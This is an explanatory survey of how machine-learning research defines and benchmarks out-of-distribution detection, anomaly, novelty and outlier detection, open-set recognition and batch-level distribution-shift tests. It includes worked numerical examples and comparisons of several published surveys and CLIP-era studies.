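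Researchers often report AUROC and accuracy separately, but some prefer a single measure that covers both detection and classification. One is the recall on known classes at a threshold that accepts a fixed share of unknown inputs, such as 10%. Suppose a system accepts 40 of 400 unknown digits and 570 of 600 known digits, and labels 540 of the accepted known digits correctly. Its recall is 540/600 = 90%. Of the other 60 known digits, it rejected 30 and mislabelled 30.

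Whether a task includes classification also affects what an engineer must build. Yang and colleagues point out that a separate novelty detector means deploying two models, one to filter inputs and one to classify them. A single network can do both jobs, but improving its performance on one may harm the other. They also cite contrary evidence, including a finding that models with better accuracy on the known classes tend to be better at detecting new ones.

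A folder holds 1,000 unlabeled images, 950 of sevens and 50 of other digits. Finding the 50 is outlier detection. There is no clean training set, so the in-distribution is whatever most of the images have in common. As with Grubbs's copper wire, the outliers are part of the data used to estimate what is normal.

A simple method counts how many other images lie within a set distance of each image. Most sevens have many neighbours, and a lone 2 has few. The method has more trouble if all fifty strays are 4s, because they lie close to one another. If the folder were 40% sevens and 60% ones, the sevens would be the outliers by definition, though few people would call them that.

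Most applications of outlier detection are in data mining, but computer vision researchers also use it, for example to clean images collected from the web before training on them. In that case they can evaluate the detector indirectly by training a classifier on the cleaned data and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

Researchers can also use the same images for either an inductive or a transductive task. If a researcher puts the training 3s and the test digits into one pile, one-class novelty detection becomes outlier detection. Yang and colleagues note that the detector must then keep all the training data to judge a test image, which takes more storage and computation. A researcher can also convert in the other direction by training a detector on the whole pile as if everything in it were normal and then scoring the same pile.

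### Photographs of products and house numbers

None of these digit tasks is sensory anomaly detection, which requires a change in appearance without a change of class. The usual benchmark is MVTec-AD, a set of industrial inspection photos of products with and without defects. A bottle with a broken rim is still a bottle, so P(X) changes while P(Y) stays the same. This holds only if the label names the product and not its condition, as with the bottling plant discussed earlier.

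A defect may take up only a small part of the image, so detectors for this task benefit from focusing on local regions and low-level features. Yang and colleagues also classify the detection of forged artworks and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) as sensory anomaly detection. They add that in all anomaly detection, the "open world" is usually only partly open. An inspection system checks one product on one assembly line, and someone building a detector for non-hotdog images typically assumes that users will send photographs, not sketches.

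In the standard example of OOD detection, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 must reject images from SVHN. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The two datasets share no classes, so the pair meets the condition for semantic shift.

The pair also differs in almost everything else, including colours, backgrounds and composition, so a detector can succeed by detecting either the new content or the new style. In the MNIST split, the format and handwriting style are much the same for 0 to 5 as for 6 to 9, so the detector has to rely on the shape of the digit. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, the unknown inputs in early work on novelty detection and open-set recognition resembled the training data in style, while OOD detection faces much more diverse inputs. The review also simplifies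 the framework by pairing semantic shift with OOD detection and covariate shift with anomaly detection. This leaves out semantic anomaly detection, where the anomaly is an object of another class.

Researchers who combine datasets must check that the datasets share no classes. Yang and colleagues report that some early work skipped this check, which made its results inaccurate. If one in ten of the supposed OOD photographs showed a dog, which is a CIFAR-10 class, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those photographs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Its measured FPR95 would then be about 9.5% instead of zero.

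### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

Yang and colleagues say that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem, which is to classify inputs from known classes and reject the rest. They list three differences between them, none of which corresponds to any of the four questions.

**Benchmarks.** Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class, for example into digits 0 to 5 and digits 6 to 9. Researchers in OOD detection use one whole dataset as ID and several others as OOD.

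**Extra training data.** Scheirer and colleagues, who introduced open-set recognition, worried about regions of feature space far from any training example. A linear classifier divides the space with a plane and labels everything on one side "cat", including points that look nothing like any cat in the training data. They added a second plane, so that "cat" covers only the slab between the two. Later researchers wanted theoretical guarantees that limit the risk from these regions, so they discourage the use of additional training data.

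OOD detection has no such rule. Many of its methods use outlier exposure, in which the classifier also trains on images from elsewhere and learns to spread its predictions evenly over the classes for those images. Yang and colleagues say that detectors trained this way generally perform much better, but that the gain depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the ones encountered later. Outlier exposure also requires removing any ID images from the outlier set before training.

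Open-set recognition mostly concerns classifying each whole input into one class. Work on OOD detection also covers multi-label images, object detection, image segmentation and time series.

The differences in benchmarks and breadth reflect what researchers in each field tend to study, and they do not change the right answer for any given input. The rule about extra data matters more in practice, because comparing an open-set method with an OOD method that uses outlier exposure does not show which is better designed unless both had access to the same data.

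The difference in benchmarks has since faded. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, revisited the framework after the arrival of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text that can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. They counted papers at leading venues that applied such models to each task, up to June 2024:

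| Task | Papers |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 13 |
| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 2 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |
| Open-set recognition | 0 |

Researchers now divide the classes of ImageNet into known and unknown ones, as in open-set recognition, but call the task "hard OOD detection". Miyai and colleagues conclude that the boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection has effectively disappeared.

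They also suggest why research on the other tasks has slowed. Scores for one-class novelty detection had already reached about 99% on the usual datasets, and CLIP needs so little extra data that researchers have less reason to clean large unlabelled collections. The count shows where researchers publish, but a task may still matter to people who do not write papers about CLIP. Miyai and colleagues expect that harder datasets with finer distinctions could revive novelty detection.

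CLIP also complicates the fourth question. A user can type "cat" and "dog" and ask the model to reject everything else without supplying any training photographs. The in-distribution is then a list of names, and a fox is OOD because it matches neither, even though CLIP was very likely trained on images of foxes. This is inductive in that the detector evaluates new inputs one at a time, but the task may have no training set.

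### Tasks that fit badly

Yang and colleagues note that density-based methods for OOD detection are an exception to their diagram because they do not need to classify ID inputs. These methods model P(X) for all the ID data together and flag inputs that have low density under the model. Trained on CIFAR-10 without its labels, such a detector does what the framework calls multi-class novelty detection, but researchers class it as OOD detection. These detectors often perform worse than those that use a classifier, and several teams have found that a density model can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID ones.

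Yang and colleagues note that outlier detection also fits their framework poorly, because it has no train-test split, and that papers specifically on it rarely appear at recent deep learning venues. They include it because outliers are intuitively a kind of OOD input and because readers confuse the terms. They leave out anomalies that depend on context, such as the shopper spending 1,000 dollars in July, and anomalies that consist of a group of inputs.

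The first question is hard to answer when the two shifts occur together, as they often do, for example with foxes at night. Yang and colleagues say a model should then detect the new class while remaining robust to the change in appearance. The 2024 revision tries to clarify the distinction by defining covariate shift as a deliberate change to the inputs but not the label space, and semantic shift as a deliberate change to the label space. This works for benchmarks, where a researcher has chosen what to vary, but it is less helpful for a system in use, where changes such as the light at sunset alter how cats look without anyone intending it.

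The first question still needs some answer. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 theoretical study which concluded that detection is impossible without restricting which distributions count as OOD. In outline, this is because any detector that accepts some inputs will miss everything drawn from a distribution made up entirely of inputs it accepts.

### Just outside the framework

Yang and colleagues also discuss several neighbouring problems that they do not count among the five. The MNIST digits show why they fall outside.

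**Learning with rejection** allows a classifier to decline to answer, and dates back to work on abstention from 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a refusal. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the highest is p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should refuse whenever p is below 0.8. It should therefore refuse to label a smudged digit that has a 55% chance of being a 4 and a 45% chance of being a 9. Both digits are known classes, and the image may come from the same source as the training data, so there may be no shift to detect. Open-set recognition and OOD detection can also refuse, but they do so because the input belongs to none of the known classes.

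In **domain generalization**, a classifier must label inputs correctly despite a covariate shift. For example, a classifier trained on MNIST should also be able to read the house numbers in SVHN, because they show known classes in a new style. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to reject the same images because it has no digit classes. Domain adaptation is closely related, but the classifier is also trained on a few examples from the new setting.

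**Novelty discovery** resembles outlier detection in that the system receives all the observations at once. For example, given labelled images of the digits 0 to 5 and a large unlabelled collection, it might have to sort the new digits into groups. Unknown classes can make up most of the unlabelled collection, so outlier detection's assumption that the majority is normal no longer holds.

**Open-world recognition** extends open-set recognition by also learning the unknown classes. A system trained on the digits 0 to 5 first rejects images of 7 as unknown. Once those images have labels, the system adds "7" to its classes without retraining from scratch. The four questions describe a task with a fixed in-distribution, but here the in-distribution grows, so a 7 that was OOD before the update is ID after it.

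## Where other surveys draw the lines differently

Yang and colleagues divide the field using four questions. Other surveys use the same names but draw the boundaries between problems differently, so two papers on "novelty detection" can describe different tasks and each use the term correctly according to the survey it follows.

### How many classes the model knows

Salehi and colleagues organize the tasks by the number of known classes. A dataset has N classes, and the model trains on K of them. In open-set recognition, the test set contains all N classes, and the model must label inputs from the K known classes and reject the rest. Novelty detection, which they equate with one-class classification, is the extreme case where K is 1, so the model only accepts or rejects each input. They regard OOD detection with several known classes as essentially the same task as open-set recognition,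 though with a wider range of applications and methods.

This arrangement is simpler than the four questions, but it doesn't distinguish systems that only detect unknown inputs from those that also classify the known ones. In Yang and colleagues' framework, a detector that trains on the digits 0 to 5 and outputs only "known" or "unknown" does multi-class novelty detection. On the K-of-N scale it has K = 6, the same as an open-set system that also identifies the digit.

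The scale also doesn't show how training changes at its lower end. A six-way classifier has to learn features that tell the digits apart, but a network trained on one class can meet its objective by giving every input the same output. Salehi and colleagues report that Deep SVDD, the hypersphere method, does this if it trains for too long, mapping every image, normal or not, to a single point.

They also describe how researchers usually test each kind of detector. Suppose one dataset contains photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, and another contains house numbers. Researchers would typically train a novelty detector on the cats alone, an open-set system on the cats and dogs, and an OOD detector on all three animals.

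| Test photograph | Novelty detection | Open-set recognition | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Dog | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Fox | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| House number | Rarely in the test | Rarely in the test | Reject |

These are only habits. Salehi and colleagues point out that nothing in the definition of open-set recognition excludes the house numbers. But because of the habits, AUROCs from the three fields measure different things, since the same fox counts as unfamiliar in two of the tests and familiar in the third.

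### Whether the training data may contain anomalies

Yang and colleagues separate anomaly detection from novelty detection mostly by motive. Salehi and colleagues instead distinguish them by how clean the training data is. Novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection all assume that every training example is normal. Anomaly detection uses unfiltered data, so some examples may be abnormal. Their example is physical measurements, where noise is unavoidable and the algorithm has to find the normal examples by itself. In many other applications, a clean training set is easy to collect.

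Hojjati and colleagues express contamination as a number, the pollution rate η. If P⁺ is the distribution of normal data and P⁻ the distribution of anomalies, the training data follows

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

The rate matters when an engineer sets a threshold. Suppose she has 1,000 unlabelled training images and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. Suppose also that the score ranks every anomaly below every normal image.

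- If η is 0, the 50 rejected images are all normal, and the detector will reject about 5% of normal images in use.
- If η is 5%, the 50 rejected images are exactly the anomalies.
- If η is 10%, the detector rejects 50 anomalies and accepts the other 50, so it will go on accepting about half of such anomalies in use.

A real detector would do worse, because the anomalies also affect what it learns to treat as normal. Hojjati and colleagues add that a method based on this formula needs a value for η and an assumption about P⁻, and that these assumptions may make it generalise less well.

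Salehi and colleagues' survey treats a contaminated training set as one version of anomaly detection, and the simplified version sets η to zero. Other writers describe the training set differently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey organised by task, write that anomaly detection typically trains on normal samples only. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, describe the usual training set as unlabelled and "mostly normal". A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "unsupervised anomaly detection" whether the training set was clean.

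The contamination criterion also makes anomaly detection very similar to outlier detection, because both start from an unlabelled collection in which most items are normal. The remaining difference is that outlier detection searches that collection for odd items, while anomaly detection uses it to judge new inputs.

### Whether a novelty is still normal

Hojjati and colleagues adopt definitions from the 2021 survey by Ruff and colleagues, in which an anomaly comes from a distribution other than P⁺, the distribution of normal data. An outlier comes from a low-probability part of P⁺. A novelty comes from a region of P⁺ that is new because P⁺ has changed over time. Their examples of the three are, in order, a zebra, a very small horse and a horse of an unseen breed.

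Hojjati and colleagues count a novelty as normal. The normal class has grown, so the sensible response is to update the model, as analysts do when they add a new discussion topic to their model of a newsgroup. For Salehi and colleagues, a novelty belongs to a class outside the known one, and the model should reject it.

A detector may be unable to tell an outlier from a novelty. Suppose one horse in a thousand belongs to the Falabella breed, and the training set has 500 photographs of horses drawn at random. The chance that none of them shows a Falabella is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If none does, a Falabella that appears later is still an outlier, because the distribution always included the breed, but the detector cannot distinguish it from a breed that did not exist when the photographs were collected. Only information about how P⁺ has changed can separate the two cases.

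### Whether the training data has labels

Lu and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from OOD detection chiefly by labels, since anomaly detection usually works without them and OOD detection starts from labelled categories. They also say that anomaly detection looks for perceptual faults, while OOD detection looks for new categories. They add that anomaly detection researchers also use AUPRO, a pixel-level performance measure. The perceptual criterion excludes semantic anomaly detection, and the choice of measure depends on the benchmarks.

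Liznerski and colleagues explain the practical basis for the label criterion. An anomaly detector can be used for OOD detection by ignoring the class labels and treating all the training data as normal, although it will typically perform worse than a method that uses the labels. But an OOD detector that depends on a classifier's outputs can't be used for anomaly detection when there is only one class.

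Lu and colleagues distinguish the remaining problems by how familiar the setting is. Novelty detection finds surprises in a familiar context, such as a new species or a new topic. Open-set recognition looks for new classes within the same domain as the known ones, while OOD detection covers any OOD data. A fox would fall under open-set recognition, but a house number would fall only under OOD detection. Lu and colleagues make this contrast part of the definition, whereas Yang and colleagues treat it as a common practice in building benchmarks.

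### One breed and one folder under four surveys

Two cases show how much these choices matter. In one, a detector that trained on photographs of dogs meets a breed that was not among them. In the other, somebody has a folder of unlabelled dog photographs with a few foxes mixed in. Applying each survey's definitions gives these results:

| Survey | New breed, when the only label is "dog" | New breed, when the labels are breeds | Folder of dogs with a few foxes |
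|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Familiar | Semantic shift; the task's name depends on whether the system must also name breeds | Outlier detection, if the aim is to find the foxes |
| Salehi and colleagues | Familiar | Open-set recognition, or novelty detection if the model knew only one breed | Anomaly detection |
| Hojjati and colleagues | Novelty | OOD detection | Anomaly detection with η above zero |
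| Lu and colleagues | Novelty | Open-set recognition | Outlier detection |

In the last two columns, the surveys disagree mainly about names. An engineer would reject the new breed under every survey if the labels are breeds, and would look for the foxes whatever the search is called. The disagreement in the first column matters more, because Yang and colleagues want the detector to accept the new dog, while Hojjati and colleagues want it to flag the dog. A benchmark that follows one survey would count the other's correct answer as a mistake.

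### In-distribution as a list of names

All these definitions derive the in-distribution from a dataset. With CLIP, the user can instead define it with a list of class names.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define OOD by the user's list of class names, not by the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. If a user deletes "dog" from the list, every dog photograph becomes OOD, even though the model hasn't changed. Miyai and colleagues adopt this definition in their revision of Yang and colleagues' framework, and write that being OOD now has nothing to do with CLIP's training data or its ability to generalise. They leave the definition of anomaly detection unchanged, because a factory decides what a normal bottle looks like regardless of what a model can recognise.

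Ming and colleagues' Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) turns the list of names into a detector. For each name, CLIP encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" and measures its similarity to the image. MCM applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest value as the familiarity score.

The softmax helps because an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every name. Suppose the names are "cat" and "dog". A cat photograph has similarities of 0.24 and 0.16, and a fox has 0.25 and 0.24. The highest similarity wrongly ranks the fox as more familiar than the cat. The softmax ranks them correctly, with 0.52 for the cat and 0.50 for the fox. The softmax does better here, although the maximum logit did better for ordinary classifiers with many similar classes. Ming and colleagues prove that the softmax lowers the false positive rate if OOD images have nearly uniform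 similarities and the softmax temperature is suitable.

This definition makes a new task easy to specify, so one CLIP model can serve many tasks, but a longer list of classes can make detection much harder. When the in-distribution classes were car models and the OOD inputs were nature photographs, scenes and textures, the average FPR95 was 0.08%. It was 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes and 32.58% with a hundred.

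A text model also weakens the argument that OOD methods cannot work with a single class. A softmax over one class always gives 1, but Liznerski and colleagues compare an image with two phrases, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". The second phrase represents everything else, so the score can vary even though the user has named only one class.

### What the paper counts show

Miyai and colleagues took the view that open-set recognition had merged into OOD detection and that semantic anomaly detection had become inactive. They based this partly on counts of papers that apply models such as CLIP to images, which they found by searching the official pages of leading conferences and journals by hand. Their survey first appeared in July 2024, and the 2025 journal version extended the count to April 2025.

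| Task | Papers to June 2024 | Papers to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | 13 | 26 |
| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 2 | 3 |
| Open-set recognition | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three papers on semantic anomaly detection build general detectors for many kinds of anomaly, and they also appear in the sensory count. That leaves only the paper by Liznerski and colleagues, which Miyai and colleagues also cite as evidence that scores had reached about 99%.

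That figure comes from benchmarks where one class is normal and all the others are anomalies. Results from Liznerski and colleagues suggest that such tests are easy. A plain classifier trained to separate the normal class from just 256 random images beat the previous best methods on ImageNet, and training with a single well-chosen outlier image gave an AUROC of 79.3%. They describe the reverse test, in which all classes but one are normal, as harder and less studied, and their methods needed more outlier images to do well on it. They also found that training on random photographs did little to help a detector find defects in manufactured products.

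They also worry that CLIP may have seen the supposed anomalies in pre-training, which would make the test a weaker measure of how it handles something new. They are partly reassured by the CLIP developers' own check, in which removing overlapping data made little difference on average.

Miyai and colleagues separately attribute the lack of work on several normal classes to CLIP, which is good at telling classes apart and so poorly suited to a task that groups them together. The lack of work therefore may not mean that the task is solved. The 99% figure supports a narrower conclusion, that the standard one-class benchmarks no longer separate good methods from better ones.

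The case for merging open-set recognition with OOD detection is stronger, because it rests on definitions as well as counts. The only paper in the open-set row, *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024), defines an unknown object as one missing from the list of names that the user gives the model. OOD detection uses the same definition.

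The results in that paper also show that the merged problem remains difficult. Miller and colleagues tested the idea that models trained on internet-scale data face no unknown classes. They showed six models each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed. In the second round every answer is wrong, so a good detector should give each one a low score.

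CLIP answered 31,023 photographs correctly in the first round. At the threshold that kept 95% of those correct answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were right. CLIP accepted answers for about 34,300 (69%) of the 50,000 photographs with no correct name available. The best of the six models, with its best score, still accepted about 53%. For CLIP, the softmax again did better than raw similarity, with an AUROC of 79.7% against 72.2%.

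Ming and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 91.49% for CLIP with the full ImageNet list. This is only loosely comparable with the figure from Miller and colleagues, who counted only correct answers as positives, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of OOD images. Ming and colleagues used photographs from other datasets, whereas removing one name from the ImageNet list makes an image OOD while similar classes remain on the list. For example, ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

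When Miller and colleagues added related nouns to the list, both classification and rejection got worse, which suggests that listing every noun in the dictionary to cover all objects would not help. They also added nonsense words such as "braxl" to attract unknown objects. With 2,500 of these, one model's errors on unknown objects fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on known ones dropped from 76.8% to 68.4%.

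### Concepts that models still miss

A list of names is useful only if the model can match the names to images. If a user lists "Falabella" and the model matches that word to images poorly, photographs of Falabellas will get low scores and the detector will wrongly reject them.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, measured how often this kind of failure occurs. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, pairs images with 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fictional objects, culturally specific concepts, fine textures and things that have changed over time. The full set has 30,752 images, and a harder subset has 14,285.

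A model counts as recognising a concept in an image if the similarity it computes between them is above a threshold. Similarity values differ between models, so each model needs its own threshold. Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary images, recorded the highest similarity that each reached with any phrase in the benchmark, and set the threshold so that about 5% of those images exceeded it.

None of the 37 models reached 80% recognition on the full set or 60% on the harder subset. On the subset, average recognition ranged from 24.6% for fine textures to 68.9% for fictional objects. Newer models were not reliably better. The average on the full set was 73.6% for models from 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025.

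Several features of the benchmark make these failures look worse, or the trends clearer, than they may be.

- **The choice of hard images.** Luo and colleagues selected the harder subset with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, keeping images that it matched poorly with their phrases. All five models in the 2021 group are OpenAI CLIP models, so their low average on the subset (22.8%, against 48.4% for 2022) partly reflects the selection.
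- **Wrong images.** Some photographs came from web searches, and the initial check did not remove those that failed to show the concept. Such images match their phrases poorly, so they are likely to end up in the harder subset, where a low score would be correct.
- **Unmatched years.** The 2023 group includes a small model that recognised 1.3% of the full set. The 2024 group has only three models and the 2025 group four.
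- **The threshold.** A model could rank the correct phrase above all the others and still fail, because the test is whether the similarity exceeds a fixed value.

All 37 models match images with phrases, as CLIP does. The results do not cover assistants that answer questions about pictures, or any model released in 2026, but they show that training on internet-scale data has not made every name usable in a list.

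Luo and colleagues also use "OOD" differently from Miyai and colleagues, calling a concept OOD for a particular model if that model does not recognise it. If a user lists "Falabella" and the model does not recognise a photograph of one, the photograph is ID according to the list but OOD for that model.

The choice of reference data can affect results even more than the choice of images to detect. In a side experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the full benchmark as the OOD set and changed only the ID set. The AUROC was 0.83 with photographs of pets as ID, 0.74 with STL-10 (a small set of everyday objects and animals), and 0.40 with CIFAR-100. The last is worse than guessing, so the detector tended to score ordinary CIFAR-100 images as more out-of-distribution than images chosen for being unusual.

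## Judging single inputs and judging whole datasets

Every detector described so far accepts or rejects one input at a time. An engineer can also ask whether the last thousand inputs, taken together, come from the same distribution as the training data. Statisticians answer this with a two-sample test, which compares a reference sample with a new one. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the test flags the whole batch.

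Researchers call this dataset-level, batch-level or window-level detection, as opposed to sample-level detection, which judges inputs one at a time. The terms are confusing because "sample" means one input in "sample-level" and a whole collection in "two-sample test".

### One input and a hundred inputs

Suppose a detector gives stranger inputs higher scores, and the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then replaces the camera, and the mean rises to 0.5.

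A single score is weak evidence of which camera took the picture. The AUROC is 0.64, only slightly better than guessing. A threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags 5% of the old inputs and catches about 13% of the new ones.

The mean of 100 scores is much more informative. Its standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the threshold for 5% false alarms is 0.16. The means of new batches centre on 0.5, five standard errors from zero, and the test catches more than 99.9% of these batches.

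No cleverer rule for single scores would close this gap. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* gives the standard formula for the lowest possible error when half the inputs come from each distribution:

lowest error = ½ (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For single scores from the two cameras it is 0.20, so the best possible rule gets 40% of single inputs wrong. For means of 100 scores, TV is 0.99 and the lowest possible error rate is 0.6%. A different score might separate the cameras better, but no score can if the images themselves overlap this much.

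A batch test is worse than a single-input test at finding one unusual input. One input with a score of 6 in a batch of 1,000 raises the mean by 0.006, while the standard error of the mean is 0.032, so the batch test misses it. Testing that input on its own catches it, because an ordinary input scores that high about once in a billion times.

In many real cases, only some of the inputs in a dataset come from a new source. If 10 of the 100 inputs come from the new camera, the mean rises by 0.05, or half a standard error, and the test detects the change about 13% of the time. Testing a single input from the new camera gives the same detection rate.

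The engineer needs a larger batch to detect a smaller shift. To catch a shift of δ standard deviations 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, she needs about (3.29/δ)² inputs, which is 44 for a shift of 0.5 and about 1,080 for 0.1.

### Why label shift needs a batch

Label shift, where only the class proportions change, is the extreme case. In the 90/10 deployment, every photograph shows an ordinary cat or dog in daylight. A rule that labels every cat "shifted" and every dog "unshifted" would beat chance, with an error of 30% by the formula above. But it would reject half the original photographs, even though none of the cats is more unusual than those in the training data.

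Counting works much better. If cats and dogs are equally common, a batch of ten contains nine or more of the same animal only about 2% of the time. In a batch of 100, the expected number of cats is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so 90 cats would be eight standard deviations above that. An engineer without labels can count the classifier's predictions instead, as long as the classifier is reasonably accurate.

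### Contextual and group anomalies

Some anomalies involve more than one isolated input but less than a whole dataset. Surveys usually distinguish point, contextual and group anomalies. Yang and colleagues focus on point anomalies because they are common in practical applications and are enough to show how the tasks in their framework differ.

A point anomaly is odd by itself. The example in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) is an unusually large card payment at a restaurant in Monaco.

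A contextual anomaly is an input that is abnormal only in a particular context. Ruff and colleagues' survey *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), the source of Hojjati and colleagues' definitions, gives the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but not in the Amazon rainforest. To find such anomalies, a detector has to use P(X|T), the distribution of inputs X given the context T, instead of P(X).

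Adding the context as one more input is not quite enough. The joint probability of a purchase and its week is the probability of the purchase given the week, multiplied by the probability of the week. Christmas week is one of 52, so every purchase made then has a low joint probability, and a detector with one threshold for the whole year might flag ordinary presents.

A group anomaly, also called a collective anomaly, is a set of related inputs that is odd as a whole. A later survey with the same title, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), describes fake accounts in a social network that form an unusually dense cluster of connections, although each account looks as normal as a real one. The cat-and-dog classifier would receive a group anomaly if its camera froze and sent the same good photograph of a cat 500 times.

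A two-sample test on the photographs would detect the frozen camera, but such a test does not catch group anomalies in general. Twenty fake accounts among a million barely change the distribution of accounts, so someone must first decide which accounts belong together. A test can also miss anomalies in the order of the data. If a faulty logger shuffles a year of daily temperatures, July days end up next to January ones, but the values are the same, so a test that ignores order finds no difference. Ruff and colleagues therefore include in their definition an index that records how the points in a group are related, and they judge the group by its joint distribution.

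### How a batch test works

Two-sample testing is easy when each input is a single number, as in the camera example. But a photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and general-purpose tests lose power as the count grows. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to reduce each image to a few numbers and then run a test on those.

Some of their reductions are generic, such as random projections and principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data varies most. Others use a neural network trained to compress images, or the softmax outputs of the classifier already in use. Any reduction maps many different images to the same numbers, so a shift can in principle leave the reduced data unchanged and go undetected. Rabanser and colleagues think this is unlikely unless someone designs the shift for that purpose.

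**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** compares two samples of single numbers. For each value z, it computes the share of each sample at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the earlier example, the five ID scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four OOD scores were 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest gap is 0.8, at z = 0.5, where the shares are 1/5 for ID and 4/4 for OOD. Of the 126 ways to divide nine ranked scores into groups of five and four, 10 give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 10/126, or 0.08. Although the AUROC for these scores was 0.95, with only nine inputs the gap is not large enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

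If the reduction produces K numbers per image, the engineer runs K tests, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by raising an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 5% divided by K. That threshold is 0.5% for a classifier with ten classes and about 0.0016% for the 3,072 raw pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** handles all the numbers together. It needs a kernel, a function κ that measures how similar two inputs are, and compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

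MMD² = (average κ within the reference) + (average κ within the batch) − 2 × (average κ between them)

In the 90/10 deployment, suppose κ is 1 for two photographs of the same animal and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the training data is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Within the deployment it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and between the two it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. MMD² is 0.5 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.32, and it would be zero if the proportions matched. In practice κ decreases smoothly with the distance between two inputs. To get a p-value, one pools the two samples, shuffles them many times into new pairs of samples, and finds the fraction of shuffles in which MMD² is at least as large as the original.

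Rabanser and colleagues also tested a more direct method, training a second classifier to tell reference images from new ones. If this classifier does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of artificial shift, including noise, rotated or zoomed images, adversarial examples, and the removal of some images of one class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

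Running a KS test on each of the classifier's softmax outputs worked best overall. At the 5% level, it detected 19% of shifts with batches of 10, 47% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. KS tests on raw pixels detected 3%, 36% and 54% at the same batch sizes. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

For the best method, detection depended strongly on how much of the batch had changed:

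| Share of images altered | Batch of 10 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. They say their tests cannot decide whether any particular image is in-distribution, and that the problem reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one test image.

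Label shift was among the hardest shifts to detect. When some images of one class were removed, the best method detected the change 7% of the time with batches of 200, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Much of the difficulty is that the changes were small. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%, so a batch of 1,000 would have about 91 images of that class instead of 100. Chance alone moves the count by nine or ten.

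The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, a split that researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. Nobody would reject any of those sixes as unfamiliar, and the difference does not harm the classifier. In another experiment, the tests correctly detected that photographs of objects had been taken from different angles, and again the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. An alarm on a batch therefore shows that the data has changed, but the engineer needs some labels to find out whether the model now performs worse.

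A larger batch helps only if the reduced data reflects the shift. In a comparison in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), KS tests on softmax outputs had an AUROC of 42% for distinguishing shifted from unshifted windows of 10 inputs, 71% for windows of 100 and 100% for windows of 500. The same tests on the network's internal features stayed near or below 50% even with 1,000 inputs. The paper's own method reached 70% with 10 inputs.

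### The 2026 reproduction

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the 2018 experiments, running KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Its detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the method. This supports the 2018 results for these older baselines, but the paper did not rerun the tests on classifier outputs, which performed best in 2018.

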